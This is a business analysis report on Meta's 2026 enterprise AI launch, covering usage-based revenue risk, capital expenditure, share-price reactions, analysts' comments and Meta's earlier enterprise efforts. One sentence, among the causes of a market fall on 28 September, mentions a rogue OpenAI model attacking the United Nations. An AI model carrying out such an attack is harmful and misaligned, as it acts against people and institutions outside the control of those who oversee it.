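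Meta's enterprise AI income may not recur reliably, because the Muse API and Meta Business Agent both charge by use. A subscription for 10,000 employees usually renews until somebody cancels it, but a developer who pays by the token can switch to another model the same day. Income from both products could therefore fall quickly if a competitor offered a better model or a lower price.

Li plans to let investment in the enterprise business follow demand, and Meta can add salespeople and engineers there as it signs customers. Data centres take much longer to build, and Meta has to pay for them before it knows who will use them. The plan therefore limits what Meta could lose on a failed enterprise product but does little to reduce the much larger risk from its capital expenditure.

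Meta has not given a figure for its 2027 capital expenditure. It told investors in October that it was still preparing the budget but would keep investing heavily in its core business and newer AI projects. It also expects strong revenue growth in 2027, helped by new AI products and by AI's effect on the core business, according to the Chinese business news item *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (Yicai, 2026).

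Gerut reports that Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects technology companies' infrastructure spending to grow from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate, it would reach about $213 billion in 2027. The yearly write-off on that and the $140 billion for 2026 would be about $64 billion. Covering a tenth of the write-off at a 50% margin would take $12.8 billion of enterprise sales a year, or about 36 million seats.

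Enterprise sales would therefore have to grow quickly to keep covering the same share of the cost. In July Li said Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027, while mainly securing land and power for 2028 and beyond. Meta will decide later how many chips to buy for those later sites. If companies show little interest in Muse models by then, it can buy fewer chips, but it will still be paying for the ones it bought in 2026 and 2027.

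## How investors, analysts and the press responded

Meta's shares fell about 4% on 28 September, the day it announced Meta Enterprise Platform. A week earlier they had risen 11% in a day because of the consumer Muse agent. Most analysts quoted in the press on launch day discussed MongoDB's loss of its chief executive, and few assessed Meta's chances of selling to companies. They had little basis for doing so, because Meta had named no customers, prices or sales target.

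### Share prices on launch day

Meta published the news at 8:36 a.m. in New York, and software shares fell within minutes. South (2026), in *Why Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake All Dropped 4% Within Minutes*, gave these figures that morning:

| | Fall | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | 20.9% | $324.54 |
| ServiceNow | 5.0% | $128.85 |
| Salesforce | 4.2% | $224.13 |
| Snowflake | 4.1% | $322.30 |
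| Meta | 4.0% | $721.83 |
| A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index | 0.75% | |

MongoDB's shares fell as much as 27% during the day, according to Dina's *Next major pillar* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Deutscher put the day's loss at more than 18%.

Most of MongoDB's fall reflects Desai's departure. Meta announced nothing that competes with MongoDB's database. Snowflake, which also stores and analyses companies' data, fell only about as much as Salesforce, so fear of Meta probably accounts for no more than four or five points of MongoDB's fall. The timing made the fall worse, because MongoDB was due to host investors the next day.

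The falls in Salesforce and ServiceNow shares are a better guide to how seriously investors took Meta as a competitor, though not a very good one. South considers Salesforce the most exposed, because Meta's agents already handle sales and service conversations on WhatsApp. ServiceNow fell further, even though Meta had announced nothing that competes with it so directly. Snowflake had the weakest connection to the news and still fell 4%, before recovering about a quarter of the loss by 9:58. Investors seem to have sold software companies as a group, much as they had earlier in the year when they feared AI would replace software companies' products.

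Software stocks fell again on 16 October, with ServiceNow down 5% and Salesforce down 4% over doubts about who would pay for the AI build-out, according to Moadel (2026), in *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread*. The two falls were nearly the same size and came within three weeks, but only one followed an announcement by Meta, which suggests that software investors were nervous about AI in general.

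South gives no launch-day figure for Microsoft, whose Copilot would compete with a corporate Muse agent. Moadel (2026) reports in *Apple Falls 2% as Bank of America Flags Meta's Shopping Agent* that Microsoft's shares held steady the next day.

Meta's own fall has several possible causes. The whole market was down, which *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) attributed to the war between the United States and Iran and to a rogue OpenAI model's attack on the United Nations. Meta's shares had also reached a 52-week high of $777.59 on 24 September, so some shareholders may have taken their profits. South adds that investors were already worried about how much Meta was spending on AI.

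A 4% fall is also fairly ordinary for Meta's shares. StockStory's *Why Are Meta (META) Shares Soaring Today* (2026) counted 14 moves of more than 5% in the year to 9 September. The fall is good evidence that the launch didn't excite investors, but much weaker evidence that they thought it was a mistake.

### Meta's bigger moves in 2026

| Date | Event | Meta's share price | Explanation at the time |
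|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Meta Business Agent launch | Up more than 4% | The launch and an analyst's upgrade |
| 29 July | Second-quarter results | Down nearly 10% after hours | Falling free cash flow |
| 9 September | Day after the Muse agent's announcement | Up 6.7% during the day | The Muse agent |
| 21 September | Muse agent's success on Apple's download chart | Up 11.4% | The Muse agent |
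| 28 September | Meta Enterprise Platform launch | Down 4% | A weak market and worries about AI spending |
| 22 October | Day after third-quarter results | Up 5% before the market opened | Revenue growth and confidence in AI spending |

Meta's shares gained $76 on 21 September and closed at $741.25, their highest close of the year until then, according to *Muse登顶，扎克伯格赌赢了？* (董, 2026). The shares lost about $30 of that gain on launch day.

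董 and Dina (2026, *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent*) both credited the rise in Meta's shares to the consumer Muse agent. The research firm Apptopia estimated that people had downloaded the agent 2.8 million times in its first 12 days, 38% more than ChatGPT on the same measure. More than 95% of its users already used Facebook.

Those numbers show that Meta can quickly turn its existing audience into users of a new AI product, but they are much weaker evidence of demand from employers. Meta announced its enterprise unit a week after the jump, so hopes for that unit can't explain much of it.

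Even the consumer case was uncertain. Within 24 hours of the jump, Amazon had blocked the agent and Meta had patched a flaw in its Mac app. 董 thought the hard part would be turning downloads into purchases, and pointed out that OpenAI's Instant Checkout had lasted only six months. By the October earnings call, more than a quarter of the agent's users had bought something, which partly resolves that doubt.

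Investors reacted differently to Meta's results in July and October. In July, 董 writes, they punished Meta because free cash flow had dropped to $784 million. In October free cash flow was negative, yet the shares rose 5%. Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) linked the rise to strong revenue growth, which had added to confidence that AI spending was improving Meta's business. Revenue was about $1.3 billion higher than analysts had expected, Estrada reports. Almost all of it came from advertising, so the October rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed Meta's enterprise AI business.

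Commentators connected only one rise in the table, that of 3 June, with a product for businesses. Invezz's *Meta shares climb as AI agent strategy expands beyond advertising* (2026) put the rise at more than 4% and described Meta Business Agent as part of an effort to earn money outside advertising. But Barchart also mentions an analyst's upgrade, and it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the product and how much to the upgrade.

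### What analysts said

Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson said Zuckerberg had hired Desai, the chief executive of a public company, to show how serious he was about enterprise AI, according to 龙, in *挖来MongoDB CEO震惊华尔街，Meta高调进军企业AI业务*. The hire is good evidence of Zuckerberg's commitment in September 2026. It is weaker evidence that the commitment will last, and would be much weaker still if Desai left early or Meta gave the unit few engineers.

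The other launch-day notes that 龙 quotes are about MongoDB. Mark Cash of Raymond James said the fall was so large because investors had seen Desai as central to MongoDB's next stage of growth, especially to deeper relationships with large companies, and now had to wonder whether more leadership changes would follow.

Mike Cikos of Needham was less worried. He called the timing unfortunate, because Desai's name was still prominent on MongoDB's website the day before its investor event. But he thought Desai was leaving a stronger company than the one he had joined, with a more mature sales operation and a chief financial officer who had done well on profit margins. Cikos conceded that the departure could feed doubts about competition from Postgres, a free database, and about MongoDB's ability to make money from AI. The brokerage Piper Sandler called the share-price reaction "overdone", Reuters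 reported in *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push*.

If MongoDB loses large customers or more executives over the next few quarters, Cash's concern will look justified, while steady growth under Ittycheria would support Cikos and Piper Sandler. Cash's explanation is mildly encouraging for Meta, which needs someone who can win over large companies. But Desai had been at MongoDB for only 11 months, so investors were valuing what they expected him to do there more than what he had already done.

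The day after the launch, a Bank of America note warned that a different Meta product, its shopping agent, could hurt the most profitable part of Apple's business, and Apple's shares fell 2%, Moadel reports. According to 董, Morgan Stanley had expected the consumer agent to bring in less than 1% of Meta's revenue at first, which would be under $2.6 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and more than $8 billion once it reached a large scale. Reaching the larger figure would require fees from sellers to hold up, and more blocks like Amazon's would make the estimate look too high.

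Analysts also disagreed about whether Meta's AI spending would pay off. Before the launch, BMO Capital wrote that Meta had the "least visible return on investment story among peers", according to Barchart. Meta's forecast for 2026 capital expenditure was still $125 billion to $145 billion at the time. Lloyd Walmsley of Mizuho was more hopeful in September, when he saw the Muse agent as a meaningful step towards showing positive returns on that spending, according to StockStory.

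The two views are compatible. Better advertising can be a return on AI and still be hard to see in the accounts, because Meta can't easily separate the gains from the effect of a strong economy. Meta could report revenue from paid agents on its own line. If that figure grew quickly, BMO's criticism would be much weaker, but Meta's October results didn't separate out revenue from its models and agents.

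On the October earnings call, Li said she expected companies to adopt agents for software development, productivity, sales, marketing and customer service, which covers most of what Microsoft and Google already sell. She tied further investment to proof of customer demand but gave no threshold, such as a number of paying companies or a renewal rate, so investors can't check whether Meta has met that condition.

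### A way to justify the spending?

Much of the launch coverage repeated Meta's announcement, and there was little else to report. Collins (2026) summarized the announcement in *Meta reveals new Enterprise Platform to help businesses harness its AI power*: "Unsurprisingly, Meta wants businesses to use more AI".

Bell (2026) interpreted the launch more critically in the headline *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending*. Hutchinson had made the same point more mildly. In June, before the launch, PYMNTS's *Meta Facing Pressure to Show It Can Monetize AI Creations* relayed a CNBC report that Wang and other prominent hires were under severe pressure to produce growth that would justify the spending. A commentator in the same article said Meta hadn't taken the "most optimized route" but that its vision was now visible.

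According to 龙, Zuckerberg replied that AI strengthens Meta's advertising business and opens new sources of income. The October results support the first claim but offer little support for the second, because revenue outside advertising barely grew in the third quarter.

Bell's headline is probably right about one of Meta's motives, but customers can learn little about the products from that motive. Meta could start a business because its shareholders are impatient and still sell a good coding agent. The motive matters more to customers who wonder whether Meta will keep the unit going. If the unit exists mainly to reassure shareholders, Meta might lose interest once advertising growth is enough to reassure them.

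Renting out data centres could bring in money sooner, but 龙 notes that Zuckerberg did not make clear on launch day whether Meta planned to do so.

### Whether Meta's agents are different

The most detailed criticism of Meta's business agents came almost four months before the launch. *Meta wants to turn a billion customer chats into enterprise AI agents* (2026), an article in CIO, a magazine for technology executives, argued that Meta had to prove it was different in a market full of established suppliers such as Salesforce, Google, Microsoft and ServiceNow. The article attributes this point to "experts" but names only one, the technology analyst Carmi Levy.

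Levy thought it felt "off-brand" for Meta to compete with those suppliers for large companies' business. He saw an advantage for Meta among small and medium-sized businesses, many of which had spent years building an audience on its apps. Among larger companies, he expected "an uphill battle" against vendors that had already earned their trust and understood their more complex needs. He also said that Meta's security record, including the takeovers of Instagram accounts through its support chatbot, would not reassure the people who approve such purchases.

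A Meta spokesperson told CIO that the company could offer "both reach and context" that no other platform has. Meta does have the reach, since a business can put an agent into apps that 3.5 billion people already use. A shop's past WhatsApp conversations may also help an agent answer the next customer, but the claim about context is weaker because customers' orders, invoices and complaints are often in software from Salesforce or another supplier, whose own agents are better placed to use those records.

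The spokesperson supported the claim by saying that more than a million businesses were using Meta's agents in over a billion conversation threads, or about 1,000 threads per business. In January, however, Meta had reported only about a million conversations a week between people and business AIs. At that rate, a billion would take 19 years. Either use grew enormously in five months, or the billion includes many threads in which an agent did very little.

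Later events have mostly supported Levy. Movida's results suggest the agent works well for simple bookings on WhatsApp, which is the kind of job he expected Meta to win. Meta named no large customer with complicated internal work when it launched the enterprise unit in September. Hiring Desai is a sensible response to the problem of trust, but he will need time to make a difference.

Meta's planned team of engineers won't set it apart either. Besides the rivals already mentioned, Google Cloud announced a similar team in May, PYMNTS reported. Copying its rivals may still be wise, because large companies that expect this kind of help would otherwise reject Meta early.

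On launch day, Martin Peers of The Information argued that Meta had an advantage because it is easier to sell something new to existing customers, according to 龙. Businesses had spent $114 billion on advertising with Meta in the first half of the year. But Peers also said that Meta, though dominant in social media advertising, was entering a very crowded market where cloud providers, software companies, OpenAI and Anthropic all want the same customers.

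Peers's first point, like Desai's argument about reach, applies best to Meta Business Agent. The crowded market is a bigger problem for the Muse API and Muse Code, whose buyers can compare several models in an afternoon. The best reply to this concern is Li's, that some of the leading sellers are themselves newcomers. SpaceXAI's growth among Ramp's customers in October gives her some support, though it also means Meta has one more competitor.

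### Software companies as victims or partners

Insider Monkey's *Meta’s Enterprise Push Could Turn AI From a SaaS Feature* raised the possibility on 6 October that Meta could turn AI into a competitor to software as a service (SaaS), which companies rent over the internet. Salesforce's customer-records software is one example. A retailer whose AI agent answers customers, takes orders and follows up on complaints might need fewer Salesforce user licences.

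Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has called the general fear that AI will replace such software "crazy nonsense", Dina reports. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his view has some support, because Meta's agents for now need other companies' software, such as Shopify and Stripe, to store records and process payments. Customers are more likely to cancel some seats, as employees stop opening the programs, than to move their records elsewhere.

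### Meta's earlier attempts

Sceptics can also point to Meta's history. 龙 notes that Workplace failed against Slack, and that Clara Shih, whom Meta hired from Salesforce to lead sales of AI tools to businesses, left after a year. Shih had been chief executive of Salesforce AI. Huang reported in *Meta’s Open-Source AI Prepares to Go to Market* that she filled the new group with Meta veterans, including people who had worked on Workplace and business messaging.

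Shih, like Desai, was a prominent hire from a large software company, and the earlier effort still went off course. Meta's products are therefore stronger evidence than Luria's point about Desai that this time is different. Meta was giving away its Llama models when Shih's group was working, while Desai has models that Meta charges for and a coding agent with paying subscribers.

He also reports directly to Zuckerberg, which should help when his unit competes with Meta's advertising business for chips. A chip shortage would be a new problem for Meta's enterprise business, since Workplace needed very few chips.
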